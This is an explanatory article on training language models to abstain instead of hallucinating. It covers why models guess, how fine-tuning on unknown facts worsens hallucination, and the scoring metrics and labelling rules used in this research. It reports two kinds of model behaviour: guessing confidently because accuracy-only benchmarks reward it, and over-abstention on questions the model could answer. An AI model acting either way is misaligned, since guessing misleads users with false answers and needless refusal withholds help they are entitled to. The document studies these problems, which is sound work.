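# Teaching language models to abstain when they lack knowledge

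## Why trained models guess, and what it means to abstain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it lacks a fact, it often generates a plausible but false statement, an error researchers call hallucination. A model abstains when it declines to answer a question because it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Developers can train a model to abstain by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples.

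In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). None of the models searched the web, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave other titles and years, and named the wrong universities. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001. Answering "I don't know" would have been better than giving any of the three wrong titles, though less useful than giving the right one. Six months later, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the newer models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what PGGB stands for, and each invented a different expansion (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes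 hallucinations*, 2026).

### Abstention and its neighbours

Papers use the words "abstention" and "refusal" loosely. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and traces it to three sources: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. In the narrow sense, abstention covers only refusals that stem from the model's knowledge.

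A safety refusal comes from human values. The model declines because the request is harmful, though it may well have the information. Harmfulness depends on the request, so many models can use the same list of forbidden requests. No such list exists for missing knowledge, because a larger model may be able to answer a question that a smaller one cannot. In this literature, a question is known to a model if the model can answer it correctly from its own parameters, as decided by some stated test.

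Some questions have no answer for anyone, because they are ambiguous, lack necessary information or ask about something no one has found out. The right response to these is the same for every model. Test sets often mix them with questions that a particular model lacks the knowledge to answer. For example, the grading instructions of *AbstentionBench* (2025) put answers that are unknown and answers beyond the model's own knowledge under one heading, "unanswerable questions". But the failures can have different causes, and teaching a model more facts would not fix all of them. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have internal signs that a problem cannot be solved and still fail to abstain.

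Hedged answers are the hardest to classify. Wen and colleagues count "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. The grader in *AbstentionBench* accepts a response as an abstention if it expresses enough doubt, while a grader that checks only for the right answer could mark the same response correct or incorrect, depending on the guess. Most training work avoids this problem by using a fixed phrase such as "I don't know". The opposite error to guessing is over-abstention, in which the model declines a question it could have answered correctly.

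### Four stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, developers adjust the network's parameters so that it gives high probability to each next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model holds nearly all the factual knowledge that later stages draw on.

Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model further on prompts paired with responses to imitate, written by people or other models. Preference-based fine-tuning uses two responses to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the other. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the model directly on these pairs. Others use the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how good a response is.

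In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses instead of imitating examples. A reward function or a reward model scores these responses, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Guessing starts in the base model. Grammar recurs everywhere in the training text, but an obscure person's birthday may occur in one obituary and follows from no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound for such arbitrary facts. Let *s* be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* the number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* the number of training examples. Then, with probability of at least 99%,

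error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is roughly how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, *E* is 364. If a fifth of the facts appear once and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so the bound is about 19% minus δ. It holds even if the training text has no errors and includes plenty of "I don't know" responses. But a badly calibrated model can have an error rate below 19%, and a model that always abstains makes no errors. The theorem therefore explains why base models guess, but leaves open whether fine-tuning can stop them.

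### How ordinary fine-tuning teaches guessing

An ordinary question-answering data set supplies a ground-truth label, a correct answer from outside the model, for every question, and nobody checks whether the model already knows the fact. When the model knows it, training strengthens the link between the question and the stored fact. The model can still reduce its training error on facts it doesn't know by learning what answers of that kind look like, so it learns to produce a name when the question asks for one.

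Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) turned this into a testable hypothesis in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model learns one "blind guess" for all unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. This guess is the distribution of responses that gives the lowest total training loss over the unfamiliar examples. They expected the model to fall back on that distribution when it later gets an unfamiliar question.

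They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. For TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, they sampled twelve answers per question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then fine-tuned three copies of the model. The first copy, trained only on true answers, gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third copy, a control, saw just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned without regard to familiarity. Its rate of abstaining did not vary with how familiar the question was. The number of "I don't know" labels in the training data therefore matters less than which questions have them.

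An experiment on multiple-choice MMLU exam questions shows the fallback clearly. When the answers to the unfamiliar training examples were half B and half C, the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. When the answers were spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

Reinforcement learning produced the same pattern. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost it 3 points, and abstained when there was no penalty for abstaining. This matches the expected scores on a four-option question, where a random guess earns 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 points on average, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. The paper presents these results as curves for one small model, so they are better evidence for the direction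 of the effect than for its size.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the damage from fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model from 2023, and questions based on Wikidata facts, such as where a person was born or who founded a company. They sampled 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They built fine-tuning sets of 6,142 examples each, varied the share of unknown facts, and tested the fine-tuned models on questions that shared no people, places or other entities with the training set.

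The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, when accuracy on a development set peaked, the model had not learned most of the unknown facts. They did almost no harm at that point, since removing them from the training set hardly changed the result. They did more harm with longer training. Between the early stop and fifty passes, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the examples were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were.

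In a linear fit to these runs, accuracy started at 36.9%, rose by 7.3 points if the model learned a training set made up entirely of known facts, and fell by 8.3 points if it learned one made up entirely of unknown facts. The coefficients had the same signs but were smaller on seven kinds of question absent from the training data.

Kang's blind guess does not fully explain this, because it concerns unfamiliar questions, and the model in Gekhman's experiment also got facts wrong that it had known well. On questions that the base model had always answered correctly under greedy decoding (taking the most probable token at each step), training only on unknown facts cut accuracy from 95.6% at the early stop to 55.8% after fifty passes. Gekhman and colleagues count all such errors as hallucinations, without distinguishing facts the model has forgotten from facts it still stores but fails to produce.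 A possible mechanism, from later work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Relabelling helped here too, when Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. After fifty passes it answered 55.6%, still with 61.8% right, so long training no longer reduced accuracy.

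Multiplying the early-stop figures implies that the abstaining model answered about 36% of all the test questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. Wrong answers fell much further, from 57% to about 22%. Most users would probably accept that tradeoff, but the abstaining model ranks lower on a test that counts only correct answers.

### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

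Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of test is a main reason hallucination survives fine-tuning. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, while abstaining scores 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. The proof needs only that each question has a correct answer among finitely many plausible responses, since at least one of them must then have a probability above zero. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

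Most prominent tests give no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in 2025 and found that nine, including the science test GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench, graded responses only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate responses from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair response that contains factual errors.

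The mathematics here is trivial, and the weight of the argument rests on a claim about people: developers choose data, methods and finished models by their benchmark scores, and so pass the incentive on. The evidence for that step is indirect. In their 2026 article Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, having each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, this took GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It also took the correct answers from 49% to 42%, and accuracy fell for the other three models as well. A developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject the remedy, although the experiment cannot show how often developers do so. (Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and so have some view of how such choices are made.)

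The same article compares two OpenAI models from 2025 on these questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

### The answer threshold

The obvious repair is to charge for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, then

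expected score of answering = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*L*) = *p*(1 + *L*) − *L*.

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. With *L* = 1 it is 1/2, so a model should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. With *L* = 3 it is 3/4. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when *L* = 1 and 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points when *L* = 3, so the model should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. With *L* = 0 the threshold is zero, as in right-or-wrong grading. Kang's reward of 2, 0 and −3 is equivalent to *L* = 1.5, which puts the threshold at 0.6.

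The rule is a form of Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in pattern recognition. For a chosen threshold *t*, the penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The 2025 preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the threshold 0.75, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 article. The same three values can also serve as a ternary reward in reinforcement learning.

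Even a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models, with GPT-5-mini overtaking o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points. At *L* = 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Both totals are negative, so a model that always abstained would have beaten both. This is one reason to report coverage (the share of questions a model answers) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) alongside any single score.

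The derivation does not determine the penalty *L*. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less damage than an invented capacity limit for an elevator, and they propose stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust. The derivation also does not supply *p*, the model's chance of being right, and a model that overestimates it will answer too often even with the right threshold. When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the scoring terms, all four abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

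## How to score a model that may decline to answer

A model that may abstain can answer a question correctly, answer it incorrectly or abstain. A score has to combine the counts of these three outcomes, and two reasonable scores can rank the same models differently.

On a hypothetical test of 1,000 questions, a model answers every question and gets 600 right and 400 wrong. Its developers then try two ways of training it to abstain. The first produces Model A, which gets 500 right and 100 wrong and abstains on 400. The second produces Model B, which gets 590 right and 290 wrong and abstains on 120.

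Accuracy, the share of all questions that a model gets right, puts the untrained model first with 60%, then B with 59% and A with 50%. A gets no credit for avoiding three-quarters of the untrained model's wrong answers. Some papers instead divide the number of correct answers by the number of questions the model answered. That puts A first with 83%, but it also lets a model score well by answering very few questions. Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, compare a hypothetical model that answers all 2,500 questions in a test with a fine-tuned version that answers only ten. Both score 70% on this measure, though the fine-tuned version is nearly useless.

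### Coverage and selective risk

Let *C* be the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong answers and *N* the number of questions. Then

coverage = (*C* + *W*)/*N*

selective risk = *W*/(*C* + *W*).

The untrained model has a coverage of 100% and a selective risk of 40%. A has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 16.7%, and B has a coverage of 88% and a selective risk of 33.0%.

Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) tested a confidence filter that, at a strict threshold, let through only two answers to 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so selective risk was zero, but coverage was 0.1%. Coverage can also fall without reducing selective risk. If the untrained model abstained at random on 400 of 1,000 questions, it would get about 360 right and 240 wrong, and its selective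 risk would still be 40%.

Reporting both figures avoids these problems but doesn't settle whether A or B is better, since A has the lower risk and B the higher coverage. A single score settles this by assigning a penalty to wrong answers, whether or not its designers intended one.

One example is the F-score in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over answered questions, which simplifies to 2*C*/(*N* + *C* + *W*). A scores 0.625 and B 0.628. Answering one more question raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above half the current F-score. That threshold is about 31% for B and can never exceed 50% for any model, so the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. To avoid this while keeping a single number, the same paper suggests subtracting a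 fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

### Truthfulness and other penalty scores

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, use a weighted sum that they call truthfulness:

truthfulness = *w*₁ × (share right) + *w*₂ × (share of abstentions) − *w*₃ × (share wrong).

Their default weights are 1, 0 and 1, so the score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered incorrectly. The untrained model gets 0.20, A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.30. The answer threshold is (*w*₂ + *w*₃)/(*w*₁ + *w*₃), which is 1/2 with these weights. Raising *w*₂ to 0.5 would move the threshold to 3/4, but it would also raise the score of a model that always abstains from 0 to 0.5. Truthfulness scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same weights.

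If a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention loses none, the score is (*C* − 3*W*)/*N*. A scores 0.20, B scores −0.28 and the untrained model scores −0.60. B scores below zero because only 67% of its answers are right, and with a penalty of 3, a model needs more than 75% to score above zero.

Compared with A, B gives 90 more right answers and 190 more wrong ones. It is the better model only if a wrong answer costs less than 90/190, or about 0.47 of a right one. Working through the other pairs gives the full order:

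- below a penalty of about 0.09, the untrained model is best;
- from 0.09 to 0.47, B is best;
- from 0.47 to 5, A is best;
- above 5, it is best not to answer at all.

One reason Kalai and colleagues give for stating the penalty is that, if it is left unstated, no single model is best in general, except one that is always right. They point to exams that have stated the penalty to human candidates, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

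Papers report penalty scores on different scales. For a threshold *t*, Terven and colleagues give 1 − *t* points for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one, so at *t* = 0.75 Model A gets 0.05 instead of 0.20. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, also reports a scale on which a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0. On that scale, Model A gets 0.80 and a model that always abstains gets 0.75. All three scales rank models in the same order at a given threshold, but a gain of 0.05 on one may be a gain of 0.20 on another.

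### The accuracy-engagement distance

Tjandra and colleagues wanted a score that penalises both wrong answers and needless abstention. They treat each model as a point on a graph, with wrong answers on one axis and right answers on the other. A perfect model sits at zero wrong and *N* right. The accuracy-engagement distance (AED) is the distance from that point, scaled so that the worst possible value is 1:

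AED = √[(*W*² + (*N* − *C*)²)/(2*N*²)].

A lower AED is better. The paper at one point mistakenly describes the AED as "maximised" when every answer is right, but the formula gives zero in that case, and the paper treats low values as good in its results.

The AED separates the two models in the 2,500-question example, which score 0.30 and 0.71. In the 1,000-question test, the untrained model scores 0.400, A scores 0.361 and B scores 0.355. A lower AED is better, so B is slightly ahead of A on this measure, but A is well ahead on truthfulness.

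The disagreement comes from the squares in the AED. If a model gives up one right answer to avoid some wrong ones, then for a small change the AED improves only if the model avoids more than (*N* − *C*)/*W* wrong answers. This ratio is 400/400 for the untrained model, which breaks even by avoiding one wrong answer for each right answer lost. For A it is 500/100, so A would have to avoid more than five. Since *W* can't exceed *N* − *C*, a wrong answer never counts for more than a right one, and it counts for less as the model abstains more. Between A and B, the AED in effect weights a wrong answer at 390/910 of a right one, or about 0.43, just under the 0.47 at which the ranking flips.

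These penalties follow from the geometry, not from anyone's choice. They suit a casual trivia assistant better than one used in medicine or law, the two fields that Tjandra and colleagues give as reasons for their work.

The AED also penalizes guessing only lightly on hard tests. A model that always abstains gets √½, or about 0.71, on any test, while a model that answers everything gets 1 minus its accuracy. Lower is better, so always abstaining beats always answering only when accuracy is below about 29%. That threshold rises to 50% with the default truthfulness weights and to 75% with a penalty of 3.

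### F1 scores for answering and abstaining

All the scores so far use only a model's totals. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, also look at which questions the model abstains on. They call a question known if the model answered it correctly before training and unknown if it answered wrongly, then sort the trained model's responses into five groups.

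| | Trained model is right | Trained model is wrong | Trained model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known question | *N*₁ | *N*₂ | *N*₃ |
| Unknown question | no group | *N*₄ | *N*₅ |

*N*₃ counts over-abstentions, and *N*₄ counts wrong answers to unknown questions. One sentence in the paper swaps these labels, but the table agrees with the formulas, so readers should follow the table.

An F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For answering, precision is the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall is the share of known questions that it still gets right. For abstaining, precision is the share of abstentions that fall on unknown questions, and recall is the share of unknown questions on which the model abstains. This gives

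answering F1 = 2*N*₁/(2*N*₁ + 2*N*₂ + *N*₃ + *N*₄)

abstaining F1 = 2*N*₅/(*N*₃ + *N*₄ + 2*N*₅).

The reliability F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so a model needs to do well on both.

The totals for A and B do not determine the sizes of the five groups. Suppose that neither model gets a known question wrong, and that A has *N*₁ = 500, *N*₃ = 100, *N*₄ = 100 and *N*₅ = 300, while B has 590, 10, 290 and 110. A scores 0.83 for answering, 0.75 for abstaining and 0.79 for reliability. B scores 0.80, 0.42 and 0.55. B's abstaining and reliability scores are much lower because it abstains on only 110 of the 400 questions it doesn't know.

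These scores define knowledge by the untrained model's performance, which causes two problems. First, the same totals can produce different scores. If all of A's 100 wrong answers were on known questions and it abstained on all 400 unknown ones, its reliability would rise from 0.79 to 0.91, although a user would still see 500 right answers, 100 wrong ones and 400 abstentions. Second, the table has no group for questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards. An and Xu's own training raised one model's accuracy from 48.8% to 59.4%, so at least a tenth of the questions fit none of its groups.

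An and Xu offer the reliability F1 as a replacement for a reliability score that Hongshen Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024. That score is coverage × (1 − share wrong) + (1 − coverage) × accuracy. Its serious flaw is that replacing an abstention with a wrong answer raises the score whenever a model answers fewer than half the questions. On a test made up only of unknown questions, for example, a model that always abstains scores 0, while one that answers half of them wrongly and abstains on the rest scores 0.25. The reliability F1 avoids this on ordinary tests. On the all-unknown test, however, An and Xu have to use the abstaining F1 alone, because there are no right answers from which to calculate the answering F1.

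### Forcing a second answer

Another way to judge an abstention is to check what the model would have answered. *I-CALM* (2026) first lets the model answer or abstain, then asks for its best guess on each question where it abstained. Counting both the initial answers and these guesses, the error capture rate is the share of wrong answers that the model first withheld by abstaining, and correct answer retention is the share of right answers that it gave initially.

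Suppose A and B, when forced to answer, give the same answers as the untrained model. A withholds 300 of the 400 wrong answers (75%) and gives 500 of the 600 right ones (83%). B withholds only 27.5% of the wrong answers but gives 98% of the right ones.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two passes to compute a single number, the Refusal Index, where "refusal" means abstention. The index is Spearman's rank correlation, across questions, between the probability that the model abstains and the probability that it would be wrong if it had to answer. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

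A single run shows only one response per question, so Pan and colleagues estimate these correlations indirectly. The two passes sort the questions into four groups, according to whether the model abstained and whether its answer, forced or not, was wrong. They then assume that two hidden, normally distributed quantities lie behind these groups, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to err. They find the correlation ρ between them that best fits the four counts, and convert it:

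Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For model A, ρ is about 0.80 and the index about 0.78. For model B, they are about 0.75 and 0.74. The two models are therefore almost equally good at identifying the questions they would get wrong, and differ mainly in how readily they abstain. This distinction is useful because changing the prompt may be enough to make a model abstain more readily, while improving its ability to identify those questions is harder.

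Pan and colleagues checked this by running five models on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution. The index varied least, with an average coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 0.09, compared with 0.22 for the F-score and 0.19 for accuracy on answered questions.

The index has drawbacks too. The model must follow an instruction to answer, and a stable estimate takes about 25% more questions than the F-score does. The index also doesn't measure how useful the model is. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, abstained on 93% of the SimpleQA questions and got 2% right, yet it tied for the highest index of the 16 models tested, at 0.52.

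### Deciding what counts as right, wrong or abstaining

Every formula above uses counts produced by a grader, so the choice of grader can change the result. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched a listed answer exactly, apart from minor formatting. A reviewer, with suggestions from ChatGPT, checked a sample and found that 40 of the 62 responses this rule had marked wrong were right. They did not draw the sample at random, so the rule's true error rate may be much lower. Moon compared graders on 240 randomly chosen replies. A language model agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of them, and a grader based on fixed rules agreed on 83.8%.

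Evaluators must also decide how to score invalid responses. When a model answers directly, Terven and colleagues count an empty or cut-off response as an error. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) drops a question from the comparison if any method gives an invalid response to it. Dropping these questions isolates the decision to abstain, but hides a fault users would notice.

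### Three comparisons every result should pass

The table compares A and B with the two trivial strategies. The untrained model also represents the strategy of always answering, because it never abstains in this example. The F1 scores and the Refusal Index depend on the assumptions above.

| Measure | Untrained, always answers | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% | 59% | 0% |
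| Coverage | 100% | 60% | 88% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 40% | 16.7% | 33.0% | undefined |
| F-score | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.628 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.28 | 0 |
| AED (lower is better) | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.355 | 0.707 |
| Answering F1 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Abstaining F1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Reliability F1 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0 |
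| Refusal Index | undefined | 0.78 | 0.74 | undefined |

Forcing the trained model to answer every question shows how many wrong answers it avoids by abstaining and how many correct answers it loses. The model before abstention training can't always serve as this baseline, since many models abstain without special training. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, already abstained on about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark when prompted.

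**Always abstaining** takes no skill and scores zero on any penalty score that gives no points for an abstention, yet published methods often fail to beat it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, Wei and colleagues' training raised the same Qwen model's truthfulness from −32.4 to −1.6 on a scale of −100 to 100, which is still slightly worse than always abstaining. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to choose which of a model's answers to release, and its score on a version of the same data set also stayed just below zero.

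Moon tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 0.75, and all of them scored below zero. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, although a higher threshold should, if anything, increase it. The models responded to the wording and hardly at all to the penalty, so a high abstention rate is poor evidence of good decisions.

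Comparing a trained model only with other trained models can hide the fact that training made it worse than the untrained model. In Tjandra and colleagues' tests with sentence-length answers, the untrained model had a better average AED (0.380) than a model fine-tuned with correct answers as labels (0.399). The comparison is fairest when both models answer the same number of questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* does this by ranking one method's answers by confidence and keeping only as many as the other method gave. For Model A, this means keeping the untrained model's 600 most confident answers. If more than 500 of them are right, the developers would have done better to skip the training and filter the untrained model's answers by confidence.

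## Sorting questions into known and unknown with labelled answers

Most methods for training abstention start by finding out which training questions the model can already answer. Developers ask the model each question, compare its answer with the ground-truth label, and classify the question as known or unknown. They then train the model to answer the known questions and abstain on the unknown ones.

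*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines a model's capability on a question as its expected accuracy, meaning the probability that a response drawn at random from the model is correct. Nobody can list every possible response, so developers sample *k* of them and use

expected accuracy ≈ (number of correct responses)/*k*.

A sorting rule fixes the number of samples and the share of them that must be correct. Published rules differ widely on both.

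### One question under five rules

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) asked the model each question once and counted it as known if the answer matched the label. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) sampled ten responses and required only one to be correct. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also sampled ten, but required all ten to be correct. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses and counted a question as unknown only if every one was wrong. Kang and colleagues' rule, described earlier, amounts to requiring at least six correct answers out of twelve.

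Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of ten samples. The question is known under Yang's rule and unknown under Cheng's. Under Zhang's rule, the result depends on whether the single attempt is correct. The table also shows the chance that each rule sorts a question as known when the model's true expected accuracy is 1%, 30% or 90%.

| Rule for "known" | 3 correct in 10 | 1% accuracy | 30% accuracy | 90% accuracy |
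|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, correct (Zhang and colleagues) | depends on the attempt | 1% | 30% | 90% |
| At least 1 of 10 (Yang and colleagues) | known | 10% | 97% | ~100% |
| At least 6 of 12 (Kang and colleagues) | probably unknown | ~0% | 12% | ~100% |
| All 10 (Cheng and colleagues) | unknown | ~0% | ~0% | 35% |
| At least 1 of 256 (Wei and colleagues) | known | 92% | ~100% | ~100% |

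These figures are for independent samples and a model whose accuracy is the same under every rule. Wei and colleagues sampled at a lower temperature, which makes responses less random, so rare answers would turn up less often than the last row suggests.

The table also shows how much chance affects the strict rule, which requires all ten answers to be correct. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time fails this rule about two times in three.

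The choice of rule matters on real data too. Yang and colleagues built a training set in which Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from 2023, got half the questions wrong on a single attempt. By their account, only about a quarter of the questions were ones the model could hardly be expected to know. Switching from the one-attempt rule to the one-in-ten rule would therefore move roughly a quarter of the questions from unknown to known.

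A cut-off is an answer threshold, so it implies a penalty for wrong answers. By the formula given earlier, a cut-off of 0.1 suits a penalty of about 0.11 points, while no finite penalty justifies requiring perfect accuracy. A question with an expected accuracy of 30% is worth answering only if the penalty is below 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43. The papers seldom justify their cut-offs this way, and Cheng and colleagues say they chose theirs "for the sake of simplicity".

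The choice of cut-off has a large effect on what the model learns to do. Under the all-ten rule, Llama 2 Chat 7B counted as knowing 45% of the TriviaQA test questions. Yang and colleagues, using a more forgiving grader and a slightly different set of TriviaQA questions, found that the same model got 69% right on a single attempt. Some of that gap comes from the grading, but much of it probably consists of questions the model usually gets right but would learn to decline under the all-ten rule. Both groups found that raising the cut-off makes the trained model abstain more.

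Yang and colleagues also tried a version with no cut-off, in which they sorted each response separately. The question with three correct responses then becomes ten training examples, three with an answer and seven with an abstention. This preserves the fact that the model is right about 30% of the time on that question, but makes the training set ten times as large.

### Five places where labels enter

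Sorting is only one use of labelled answers. A method can drop labels from the sort and still depend on them elsewhere.

1. Sorting: the label determines whether the model's answer counts as correct, and so whether the question is known.
2. Writing the target answer: a training example for a known question must contain an answer to imitate. Zhang and colleagues used the label itself. Cheng's and Yang's groups used one of the model's own correct responses, but they needed the label to pick it out.
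3. Scoring a reward: in reinforcement learning, a grader compares each response with the label. Wei and colleagues' main method skips the sort, but it cannot give 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one without knowing which is which. Preference pairs that place a right answer above a wrong one need labels for the same reason.
4. Choosing a cut-off: developers who sort by some measure of confidence still have to decide how much confidence is enough, and they usually try several values on labelled questions. Choosing which saved version of a model to keep raises the same issue. Cheng and colleagues kept the one that did best on a labelled validation set.
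5. Evaluating: every score that separates right answers from wrong ones needs labels for the test questions.

A variant of R-Tuning sorts questions without labels but still uses labels in its target answers. Zhang and colleagues asked the model each question ten times, measured how much the answers differed, and classed the half of the questions with the most varied answers as uncertain. They call this sort unsupervised and say it does not require labels for the uncertain questions. But their training examples still contain the ground-truth answer to every question, followed by "I am sure" or "I am unsure".

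Labels used only for evaluation do not affect the trained model, so it is fair to call such a method label-free. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) points out that when a model abstains, even a fully labelled test has no answer to compare with the label, so the evaluator cannot count the questions the model could have answered correctly. To find them, the evaluator has to force a second answer, as described earlier.

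### What labels cost

Cheng and colleagues had 87,622 labelled questions available in the TriviaQA training set. A hospital that wants a model to abstain on questions about its own procedures is unlikely to have a comparable set, and a field only a few months old has no established question sets.

Language models can help write labels, but the process is laborious. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a set of factual questions from Wikipedia using Gemini 2.5 Pro, web search and fifteen prompts. They started with 5,000 candidate facts and discarded a fact if any question about it had several possible answers or needed clarification. About 2,200 facts remained, and a manual check removed just under 2% of those. They suggest that the same process could work in specialist domains. It would still need a trustworthy text as a source of answers.

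Existing labels can also be wrong. One TriviaQA question asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark, and its label is "True". Yang and colleagues say there is no conclusive evidence either way. One of the responses they sampled from Llama 2 before training was that no evidence suggests he was. This is arguably the best response available, but it contradicts the label. Other labels are correct at first but become outdated. For example, if a label names the current head of government, a model that gives the up-to-date answer will be marked wrong after the office changes hands. Calderon and colleagues avoided this problem by using only facts that do not change with time.

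A grader then has to compare the response with the label. Cheng and colleagues checked whether the labelled answer appeared anywhere in the response. They cite earlier work in which this kind of matching agreed with human judges about 90% of the time on TriviaQA and a little over 80% on Natural Questions.

Errors at that rate can put many questions in the wrong group, and the sorting rule determines which group. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects one correct response in ten, independently each time. A model that always answers correctly would then pass the all-ten test only 35% of the time. If the grader instead wrongly accepts one incorrect response in a hundred, a model that is always wrong would have at least one of 256 samples marked correct 92% of the time. Real grading errors tend to recur when the model repeats an answer, so they would missort fewer questions than independent errors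 would, but more sampling would not correct them.

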